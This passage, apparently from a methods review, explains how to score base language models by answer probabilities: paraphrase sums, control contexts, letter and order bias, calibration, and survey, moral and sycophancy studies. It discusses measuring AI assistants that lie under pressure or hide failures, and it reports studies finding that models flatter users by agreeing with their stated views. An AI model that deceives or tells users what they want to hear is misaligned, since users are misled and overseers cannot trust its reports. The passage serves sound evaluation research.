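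They take the maximum because they want to know whether the model has the fact in any form. A disposition test estimates which behaviour the model is more likely to write about, so the sum is the right quantity, even if the list of wordings is incomplete. Suppose a model gives five honest wordings a probability of 0.02 each, one dishonest wording 0.05, and four other dishonest wordings 0.005 each. The most likely wording is dishonest, but the honest wordings add up to 0.10 and the dishonest ones to 0.07. The maximum also tends to pick short wordings, and Janeiro and colleagues specifically asked for a very short version of each option.

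Summing the probabilities of paraphrases works best for completions of a few words, where a dozen of them can cover much of the probability. A paragraph-long reply has too many possible wordings to list. Summing over every harmful reply a model might produce is harder still, because the list would have to cover different content as well as different phrasings.

### Subtracting the margin under a control context

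The other alternative keeps the two completions the same and changes the context. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether models capture the meaning of phrases such as "let alone". A reader of "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" can infer that the tiny rock is easier to lift. So a model should assign a higher probability to "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" than to the same sentence with "harder". But any model that has learned that small rocks are easier to lift would do this anyway, and "easier" is also the more common word.

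Scivetti and colleagues therefore score the same two follow-ups after a control sentence, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one", which implies nothing about which is easier. An item counts as correct if

margin after "let alone" > margin after "or".

Knowledge about rocks and the frequency of "easier" affect both margins, so they largely cancel out. The dataset also balances the order of the two objects and which of the two words is correct. The test covered 36 models and four phrases, with about 3,500 items for each phrase. Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at chance or below, while a few only slightly larger exceeded 90%. In a harder version, the phrase implied something false about the world, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". Pythia-12B, a base model, still shifted its probability towards the implied follow-up, a change that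 would be hard to detect in the raw margin.

The calculation is the same as in PMI, which subtracts the margin after the generic prompt from the margin after the full one, but the baseline is different. The generic prompt "because" shares almost nothing with a story about a bar, so everything in the story can contribute to the difference. "Or" and "let alone" appear in otherwise identical sentences, so any difference in the margins comes from the phrase. The closer the control is to the real context, the easier it is to tell what the subtraction has measured.

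Disposition tests can use the method directly, as the earlier control with the backup log did. A study of lying under pressure could score the same honest and dishonest replies in a story where the assistant would lose its job for telling the truth and in one where it would not. If the margin for the honest reply is 2.0 nats without the threat and 0.5 with it, the threat has moved the model 1.5 nats towards the lie, and the wording of the replies probably explains little of that shift. The model still gives the honest reply the higher probability in both stories, so counting the item as a preference for lying would confuse the effect of the threat with the model's tendency under it. A study therefore needs to report both margins as well as their difference.

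## What do the probabilities of answer letters measure?

Answer-option scoring avoids most problems with length and wording. Each option's letter is one token however long the option is, so the scores don't need to be normalised for length. Odd phrasing also lowers an option's score only a little, because the option's words are already in the input and the score doesn't include their probability.

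*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* tests this by changing the formatting of the answers in three question sets and measuring the accuracy of Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on code. Random capitals lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points with full-text scoring and 1.3 points with letter scoring. Random extra spaces lowered it by 10.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

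### What the list of options adds

Scoring answer letters requires a step that scoring the full text of the answers doesn't. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of corn, with the options yellow, grey, blue and pink labelled A to D. A model has to arrive at yellow and then map it to "A". This mapping is called symbol binding, and a model can know the answer and still fail at it. For one question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability both when "A" meant pizza and when the order was reversed and "A" meant French beans.

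The same 2022 study measures binding by presenting a question with its options in every possible order and recording the share of orders that produce the most common answer. Four options have 24 orders. A model that always picks "A" picks each answer in six orders and scores 25%, while one that picks the same answer in every order scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did about half as well as Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. These models are old, but Falcon-7B, a later base model, shows the same weakness in the results from Biderman and colleagues, where it scored barely above guessing with letters. Mistral-7B did well, so size alone doesn't explain the weakness.

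Training can teach a model to bind symbols to their contents. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) does this through fine-tuning, but fine-tuning a finished base model would change the model being measured.

Listing the options also changes the kind of text the model is continuing. A prompt with a question, two lettered options and "Answer:" resembles a test paper, so a base model predicts the letter that would come next in one. If test papers usually mark the well-behaved option as correct, the letter for "It admitted the failure" may get a higher probability for that reason, even if the model would continue a story differently. The prompt also contains both options, so the contrast between them can reveal that the item is about honesty.

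### Order bias

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 whatever the options are. The honest option then scores 0.7 when it is listed as "A" and 0.3 when it is listed as "B". A test that always listed the honest option first would seem to show a preference for honesty, and one that always listed it second would seem to show the opposite. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 because the content had no effect on the answer, so the average is not evidence that the model weighed honesty against deception and found them equal.

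An average over a whole test can hide how strongly a model's answers depend on content. A model that gives the honest option a probability of 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the other half, in both orders, averages 0.5, the same as a model that ignores content. The evaluator therefore needs the score of each item in each order.

Averaging log-odds across the two answer orders also works better than averaging probabilities when the letter bias is strong. The log-odds of the honest option are c + b when it is "A" and c − b when it is "B", where c is the effect of the content and b is the effect of the letter, so averaging them leaves c. With c = 1 and b = 5, the honest option has a probability of 0.998 in one order and 0.018 in the other. Those probabilities average 0.508, which looks like indifference. The average log-odds is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The two effects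 may not add exactly in a real model, but a strong letter bias will always push averaged probabilities towards 0.5.

### Census questions put to 43 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured order bias in 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The models included base models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and instruction-tuned versions of several. They asked each model 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey. For each question, they read the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one.

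The US population divides almost evenly on the question about their sex, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions, and the spread depended on the size of the model, which suggested that something other than the questions determined the answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the answers in every possible order and defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. A model that always gives "A" a probability of 0.7 on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.2. Every model they tested had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, which tended to put nearly all the probability on one letter. Instruction-tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

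"A" normally comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position. Shuffling letters and positions independently, so that "B" could come before "A", separated the two biases in five families of models. Both were statistically significant on most questions. The bias towards particular letters was more common, and the bias towards particular positions shrank more as models grew.

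They suspected that models favour "A" because it often begins English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models favoured "I". Using labels with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced letter bias somewhat but made position bias considerably stronger. Changing the labels therefore doesn't remove the need to vary the order of the answers.

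The base models' answers became almost uniform when averaged over all orders of the options, whatever the model's size or the question. (For questions with more than six options, the average covered at most 5,000 orders.) For example, a base model gives "Yes" and "No" about equal average probability when asked whether someone has recently given birth. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even for GPT-4, which came closest to the human data, only 6 of the 25 answers were nearer to the census than to an even split.

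In opinion surveys too, models seemed most similar to the groups whose answers happened to be most evenly spread, which undermines some claims about whose opinions a model represents.

The result is less decisive for tests of dispositions. For small models with an extreme letter bias, averaging probabilities gives a near-uniform answer almost automatically, as in the example with b = 5, so the finding is more informative about the larger models. Normalised entropy, the measure of spread, falls only from 1 to 0.97 when an even split becomes 60 to 40, but a 60% lean on every item would matter in a disposition test. The census questions also don't describe a particular person, whereas a disposition item gives the model a scenario to respond to.

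### The probability that falls outside the letters

Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to one hides how small they were. Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 0.10% and "B" 0.05% after "Answer:". The two letters total 0.15%, and the other 99.85% goes to other tokens, such as a line break or the first word of a written-out answer. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.15% gives 67% and 33%, which looks like a clear preference for "A".

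The ratio of 2 to 1 is correct. As Katz notes, rescaling keeps the options in the same order and amounts to a forced choice, which assumes that the model's answer is one of those listed. But when the letters have so little probability, small irrelevant influences can decide between them. "A" is also an English word, so part of its 0.10% may belong to answers that begin "A disk error". If that part is 0.05%, the two letters are equally likely as answers and the 67% preference disappears.

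Even models trained to follow instructions can put very little probability on the answer letters. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, and for most census questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no answer letter among them until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added an instruction to respond with a single letter. A report of a letter preference should therefore include the total probability on valid answers. Worked examples or an opening bracket after "Answer:" can raise that total, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a higher total doesn't always mean better accuracy.

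Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the probabilities of answer letters. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 prompts containing a few labelled film reviews and found that it tended to repeat labels that were frequent in the prompt or near its end. After two positive examples and then two negative ones, the model heavily favoured "Negative". For one set of four examples, changing only their order raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a lettered test, a model could similarly favour "B" if most of the example answers, or the last several, are "B".

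### Calibration against a content-free prompt

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They keep the instructions and worked examples, replace the item under test with something meaningless such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but in one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divide each label's probability on a real item by its probability on the content-free one:

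corrected score(label) = P(label | real item) / P(label | content-free item).

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3 on a content-free item. The correction divides each letter's probability on a real item by these baseline values. A real item with the same probabilities gets a ratio of 1 for each letter, which means no preference between the letters. An item with 0.8 for "A" and 0.2 for "B" gets ratios of 1.14 and 0.67, which rescale to 63% and 37%. The calculation resembles domain-conditional PMI, except that the baseline keeps the examples and format of the real prompt.

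The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. With four worked examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 went from 59.1% to 79.9% on film reviews. The gains were much smaller on some tasks, including a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also depended on the content-free text. In one comparison on film reviews, it was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters.

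"N/A" can even introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when a task compares two texts and "N/A" replaces both, the model leans towards "entailment", probably because the two texts are identical. Using "N/A" for both options in a lettered disposition item might cause a similar bias. Zhao and colleagues tested label words and short answers, not option letters, so the evidence for letters is indirect.

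They could also check the correction against known answers, but a disposition test has no correct answers to show whether calibration helped. Swapping the order of the options is safer, since it uses the real item and needs only one extra run per pair. Calibration becomes more attractive as the number of options grows, because four options have 24 possible orders.

### From pairs to rating scales

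Katz extends the comparison from two completions to the points of an ordered scale. The prompt presents a statement and a scale, such as 1 for "completely literal" to 5 for "highly metaphorical", and ends just before the rating. The program computes the surprisal of each digit, which is its negative log-probability:

S(k) = −log P(k | prompt).

The curve of the values against k is lowest at the model's most probable rating. A steep curve suggests a strong preference, and a flat one suggests uncertainty.

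In one experiment, Katz paired 30 figurative statements with literal ones that shared key phrases, such as words that "hung in the air" and a banner that literally hung in the air. A pair counted as correct if the figurative statement got the higher rating. On the five-point scale, the base model Qwen2.5-14B got 95.0% of pairs right and its instruction-tuned version got 66.7%. On a nine-point scale, they got 70.0% and 68.3%. Lengthening the scale removed nearly all of the base model's advantage, though these figures are rough with only 30 pairs.

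Replacing letters with digits doesn't remove the bias towards particular labels. An instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters rated "bug" 1 on every scale Katz tried, whether the word meant an insect or a software fault. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means "highly metaphorical", would distinguish a preference for the digit from a judgment about the statement, much as swapping "A" and "B" does for a pair.

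Katz uses entropy to summarise how uncertain the rating is, but entropy ignores the order of the ratings. Suppose one item gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. The second item has the lower entropy, 1.18 nats against 1.42, although the full curve shows its probability split between opposite ends of the scale.

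What ratings measure about a disposition depends on the wording of the scale. Asking how honest a reply was tests whether the model recognises honesty. Asking how likely the assistant is to admit a failure comes closer to predicting behaviour, but the answer is still a judgement about a story, not the probability the model assigns to the story itself.

### Letters and written-out answers on the same items

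The 2022 study of symbol binding also scored the same questions in both formats, with five worked examples in each prompt. The figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly. In the baseline column, each answer's probability is divided by its probability after a bare "Answer:".

| Model | Test | Sum | Per-token mean | Divided by baseline | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenBookQA (science) | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
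| GPT-3 | StoryCloze (story endings) | 75.2 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3 | RACE-m (reading) | 55.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 50.2 |
| Codex | OpenBookQA | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| Codex | StoryCloze | 80.8 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| Codex | RACE-m | 63.4 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 89.2 |

GPT-3 did worse with letters than with the best full-text rule on all three tests, and Codex did much better. On the science questions, Codex was 42 points more accurate than GPT-3 with letters, but only 8 points more accurate with the best full-text rule. Fine-tuning on Python code is unlikely to have taught Codex that much science. It may have taught Codex to link each letter to the answer it labels, since code constantly uses symbols to stand for other things, although a version of GPT-2 tuned on code showed no such gain.

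A disposition test could give misleading results in the same way. Suppose a model prefers the honest option on 80% of items, but binding works on only half of the items. Letter bias decides the rest, and because the order of the options is balanced, the model picks the honest one half the time. The measured preference rate is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If more training raises the share of items with working binding to 90%, the rate rises to 77%, although the disposition hasn't changed. Control questions in the same format, such as "Which option says that the failure was hidden?", would show how much of the increase is due to binding.

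Letters also force a choice between options that a model might reject separately. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked instruction-tuned models to pick the moral of a fable from five options, then asked about each moral separately as a true-or-false question. Replacing the correct moral with "None of the other options" lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 30.1%. About a fifth of the wrong morals GPT-4o chose, and 38% of those Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose, were ones the same model had called false when asked about them separately. Adding "It did neither" to a disposition item is therefore a weak check, because a model may still choose one of the other options even if it would reject both when asked about them separately.

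## What have these scores shown about stances, moral judgments and sycophancy in base models?

Researchers have used answer probabilities to study which political opinions and conduct a model favours, and how readily it agrees with the person addressing it. The same score can have three explanations. The model may give one answer a higher probability whoever is speaking, which is the closest a base model comes to holding a view. It may be predicting what the speaker in the prompt would say, since it was trained to continue documents by many different authors. Or the score may come from the format, for example from a bias towards the letter "A".

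These explanations imply different results. If the format produced the score, reordering the options or rewording the question should change it. If the score is a prediction about a speaker, it should change when the prompt describes a different speaker. If it reflects the model's own view, it should stay the same under both changes. Much of the best-known evidence comes from trained assistants, so it also matters which results come from base models.

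### Turning answer letters into opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls that Pew Research ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to trust in science. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the log-probability of each answer letter. They converted these into probabilities that add up to one, leaving out "Refused", which they analysed separately. They call the result the model's opinion distribution, though they don't regard models as having opinions.

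Pew's data give a matching distribution for all respondents and for each of 60 demographic groups. To compare a model with a group, Santurkar and colleagues number the options from 1 to N and compute the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option costs 1. The alignment score is then

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

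averaged over the questions. Suppose everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "Not at all". A model that puts all its probability on the next option, "A fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on "Not at all" scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would treat the two answers as equally wrong.

The table shows some of the scores for two base models, ada (350 million parameters) and davinci (175 billion), and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human feedback.

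| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of political moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The models OpenAI had trained further were closest to liberal, well-off and well-educated people. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, such as approving of Joe Biden. Each of the 60 groups resembled the whole sample more closely than any model did.

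Even if later training makes models more liberal, the alignment score can't show that base models held ordinary opinions beforehand. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model that ignores the question and spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83, while a model that puts everything on the group's most popular answer scores 0.67. The real scores are similar. For the five political groups, the base models scored between 0.77 and 0.82, and text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers to census questions become almost uniform once order bias is averaged out, so the base models probably scored well here because they also spread their probability almost evenly.

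Two other results fit this explanation. The four base models put 13% to 21% of their answer-letter probability on "Refused", although only about 1.5% of people refused to answer. An even spread over four opinions and a refusal would put 20% there. The partisan differences were also tiny, with ada scoring 0.805 for Republicans and 0.804 for Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the options shuffled, and the ranking of models and groups hardly changed. But a model that spreads its probability evenly does so whatever the order of the options, so shuffling them can't reveal the problem.

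The leftward shift in trained models is better supported, but the comparison behind it is loose because text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model than davinci. Text-davinci-001, a model the same size as davinci that OpenAI fine-tuned on answers written by people, scored only 0.011 higher for very liberal than for very conservative respondents, compared with 0.050 higher for text-davinci-003.

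Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether describing a speaker changes the answers. On 500 questions where groups often disagree, they described the respondent as a member of a certain group, using an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend. Most models' answers, though not ada's, moved somewhat closer to the group's. Scores usually improved by about the same factor for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others. The improvement also overstates the effect, because the score uses whichever of the three descriptions worked best on each question, and would rise even if the descriptions changed the answers at random. These results give little sign that the models hold a view or make a well-informed prediction about the speaker. For the older base models, format explains most of what the survey measured.

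### Forced answers and the Political Compass

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged opinion surveys more strongly in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They studied the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic axis and a social one. The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four answers.

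Röttger and colleagues also tested ten chat models without forcing them to choose an option. Five of them, including both versions of GPT-4, chose an option for at most one proposition, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, chose one for only 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 responses that chose no option, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold an opinion. Forcing an answer therefore changed what the models did, rather than just revealing answers they would have given anyway.

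Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its position from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), where a lower first number means further left and a lower second number means more libertarian. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14.

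They then asked both models to write a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the written one, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition switched the other way. If the two formats were noisy measures of the same opinion, the switches would go in both directions, so at least one format pushes the answer towards agreement or disagreement whatever the proposition says.

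The test still has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites David Rozado's finding that models lean in a consistent direction across different questionnaires. The paper also limits its claim to positions on the test, not unconstrained political reasoning. Röttger and colleagues' data fit this modest claim, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. But if the questionnaires share a multiple-choice format, their results may agree partly because of that format's biases, so the consistency doesn't answer the finding about written opinions.

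Röttger and colleagues tested no base models, and their result can't simply be applied to them, because base models don't decline to answer by saying they are an AI. In one respect the problem is worse, because rescaling the letter probabilities always forces a choice. For some of Santurkar and colleagues' models, the answer letters held as little as about 30% of the probability on average. The only relevant evidence in Röttger and colleagues' review comes from a study that paraphrased the propositions and the prompt, and found the base model GPT-2 the least stable of the models it tested.

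The instability also means something different in a base model. Röttger and colleagues draw on a description of base models as mixtures of many possible characters, developed by Murray Shanahan and others. On this account, a base model has no single set of political opinions to measure. Its score for "agree" averages over the kinds of people who might be answering, and each change in the prompt changes who those people are likely to be. Training an assistant narrows the mixture towards one default character, so it makes more sense to ask about an assistant's opinions. Röttger and colleagues place the chat models they tested somewhere between a broad mixture and a single character, with stable answers to some propositions and scattered answers to others. They recommend making claims about a model's answers in a specific setting rather than its opinions in general, and the case for this is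 stronger still for base models.

### Choosing between actions

Moral scenarios avoid one difficulty with surveys, since they are about what to do in a situation and not what the respondent is like. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built 1,367 of them for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, each with a short context and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity set, and three annotators checked each scenario. An older OpenAI model expanded 100 handwritten examples into the high-ambiguity set, and Scherrer and colleagues reviewed the results.

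They define a model's probability of choosing an action, the action likelihood, by adding up the probabilities of every response that expresses that choice:

P(action | scenario) = Σ P(response | scenario), over all responses that choose the action.

Scherrer and colleagues use sampling to estimate an action's total probability across all its wordings, a sum that would remove surface form competition. They ask each question in six forms (three templates, each with both orders of the actions) and sample five responses per form for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for high-ambiguity ones. Matching rules assign each response to an action, and averaging over the six forms gives the marginal action likelihood. With the 60 samples for a high-ambiguity scenario, the standard error of a probability near 50% is about 6.5 percentage points, so the method can detect an 80 to 20 split but not a slight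 preference.

Averaging over question forms, like averaging over letter orders, gives 50% both to a model that always picks the first option and to one that is undecided. Scherrer and colleagues separate them with two further measures, the average entropy within each question form, in bits, and the similarity of the answers across forms. Both are 0 for the model that always picks the first option and 1 for the undecided one. OpenAI's smallest models looked undecided on the easy scenarios, but these measures showed that their answers depended on the template and the order of the options. Some apparent uncertainty also comes from the scoring, which assigns 0.5 to any question form for which the model gives no valid response.

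Most of the 28 models strongly preferred the better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios. This is weak evidence about their dispositions, because unacceptable options such as hitting a pedestrian are exaggerated. The errors are more informative. At least 7 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck or take an unnoticed shortcut in a marathon. Sports writing often treats faking a foul as part of the game, which may explain some of these errors.

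In the high-ambiguity scenarios most models were uncertain, but some large commercial models had clear preferences, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely with each other, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.75. None of them correlated above 0.28 with any open-source model that was similarly confident and consistent. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the scenarios and found that changing the question type made answers much less consistent in the ambiguous cases, so these preferences need to be checked across formats.

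All 28 models in the study were fine-tuned for instructions or dialogue, so none is a base model. The open-source models were fine-tuned only on academic task collections, and all of them except Google's Flan-T5-XL showed no clear preference in most of the ambiguous scenarios. A base model might behave the same way, but the study didn't test any, so its results are not evidence of what pretraining teaches.

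### Scoring moral verdicts directly

Liga and colleagues scored verdicts in base models as completions of phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The components that produce the verdicts worked in much the same way before and after instruction tuning. These models therefore lean towards well-regarded conduct before anyone trains them to behave as assistants.

Format explains less here than in the opinion surveys, because the matched pairs have no lettered options. The components that carry the lean also matter in text that Liga and colleagues did not write. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test cases, removing ten of the attention heads that carry the lean reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

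The models also distinguish moral standards from other standards when prompted to. After five example sentences, they completed a phrase followed by "is a matter of" with a word for one of five standards, such as morality or manners. In 81% to 92% of cases, they gave the highest probability to the word for the standard that human annotators had chosen. In many cases, the models also gave more weight to a harm to other people than to the same harm to oneself, as most people's moral judgments do.

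These results are consistent with the model predicting very well how people write about conduct. The phrases have no named speaker, so the model completes them as a typical writer would, and a typical writer usually disapproves of mocking a crying child. In this sense the base model has a moral view that doesn't depend on a particular character, but it is the common view in its training text. The experiments didn't test whether a prompt written by a cruel narrator would reverse it.

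A base model's moral verdicts also don't show what it predicts people will do. A model can give "wrong" a much higher probability than "justified" after "Lying to your manager is morally" and still give a high probability to a story in which an employee lies to her manager, because fiction often shows people doing things the author disapproves of. To find out what a model predicts an AI character in a story will do, a safety researcher has to score completions that describe the character's actions.

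### Two opposite results on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using dialogues between a "Human" and an "Assistant". In a typical item, Alice introduces herself as a language processing researcher, says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, and asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. The options are "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree", and the score is the share of items on which the model gives the higher probability to the letter matching the user's view.

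Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size. It depended very little on the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between responses, and was just as strong in models with no RLHF. Perez and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model might learn this tendency from online discussions between people who share opinions, such as those on Reddit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites the result as early evidence that sycophancy can get worse with scale.

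The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found the result strange in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, because a base model should be well calibrated about what comes next in a document, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares Alice's opinions. The post reports the same kind of test on OpenAI's models, using the questions about language processing. The base model davinci gave the matching answer an average probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%, where 50% means no effect. The probability did not rise with model size. Leo Gao of OpenAI ran the test on the base version of GPT-4, which outsiders couldn't generally use, and got 56.7%. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did favor the user's view.

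Several differences between the two tests could explain the disagreement, though the difference in scoring probably explains little of it. Perez and colleagues counted how often the matching letter was more probable, while nostalgebraist averaged its probability. A model that gives the matching letter a probability of 55% on every item would score 100% by the first measure and 55% by the second. But nostalgebraist's results hardly changed when recomputed as a count.

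Anthropic's prompts also ended differently, with the assistant saying "I believe the best answer is" before the letter. Adding those words to an otherwise identical dialogue format raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Another suggestion was that Anthropic's model with no RLHF might not have been a true base model, because the company sometimes trained models to imitate the effect of a prompt full of polite, helpful conversations. Perez replied that the models in the paper had no such training.

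OpenAI's low scores may also be partly an artefact. GPT-3 is weak at symbol binding, or connecting an option's letter with its content, which could hold davinci's score near 50% however sycophantic the model was. This is unlikely to explain the base GPT-4's score, since even the far smaller Mistral-7B can use lettered options. Weak symbol binding could also have produced part of the trend that Perez and colleagues reported, as larger models became able to use the letters. It can't explain why their largest models agreed with the user so strongly, because a high score requires the model to connect the right letter with the user's stated view.

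After these checks, the most likely remaining explanation is a difference between the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their base models on different text, and text with more transcripts of agreeable assistants, or more discussions among like-minded people, would produce a higher score. Neither company has published its training text, so this explanation is inferred by ruling out the others. The results are still evidence against the idea that any base model becomes sycophantic once it is large enough.

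### Later evidence on base and trained models

Newer base models seem to agree with users more than OpenAI's did, though less strongly than trained assistants do. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training, using the items from Perez and colleagues on politics, philosophy and language processing. The table shows how often the models sided with the user, in percent.

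| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B (base: Llama 3.1) | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |

These scores come from a different measurement than those of Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist, though they look like a middle position between the two. Yang and colleagues had the models write answers, used a language model to judge whether each answer sided with the user, and dropped those with no clear stance. If a base model gave a clear stance on only half the items, the 71% would describe only that half. Scoring the answer letters of these models would show how much of the gap with OpenAI's 54% comes from the method.

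Whether base models are more sycophantic than instruction-tuned ones depends on the test. Yang and colleagues also gave the models mathematical and medical questions, and pushed back whenever an answer was correct. The base models switched to a wrong answer in 59% to 78% of cases, compared with 51% to 61% for the same models after instruction tuning. On requests for personal advice and similar prompts, measured by how far the response flattered or excused the user, the base models scored 41% to 53% and the instruction-tuned ones 75% to 84%. Base models may give way under correction because they predict text, and in written dialogues people often concede when confidently corrected. They may also have weaker knowledge of the answers.

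Instruction tuning accounts for much of the rise on opinion questions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same with Google's models, where the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model, PaLM-8B. It also reports, as Perez and colleagues do, that sycophancy grows with scale. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in longer conversations, where the larger of the 17 models tested resisted pressure from the user better. Resisting sustained pressure and not echoing an opinion in a single turn may be separate abilities, so these results don't establish how sycophancy in base models changes with size.

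### Separating a view from agreement with the user

A sycophancy item can be scored twice, once with a user who accepts the claim and once with a user who rejects it. The log-odds of "Agree" are v + s for the first user and v − s for the second, where v is the model's general lean towards "Agree" and s is the effect of the user's opinion. The two scores therefore separate v from s, as with the twin backup stories. The letters labelling the answers should also swap places.

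Preference rates can hide s completely. With invented values for two models:

| Model | v | s | Log-odds of "Agree", user accepts | Log-odds of "Agree", user rejects | Matches the user | Average probability of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 100% | 62% |

The user's opinion has the same effect on both models, but the first leans so far towards the claim that it favours the claim with both users. Counting matches therefore makes the first model look unaffected by the user's opinion and the second look completely sycophantic, although their average probabilities are nearly equal. Reporting v and s separately shows both how far a model leans towards the claim and how much the user's opinion shifts it.

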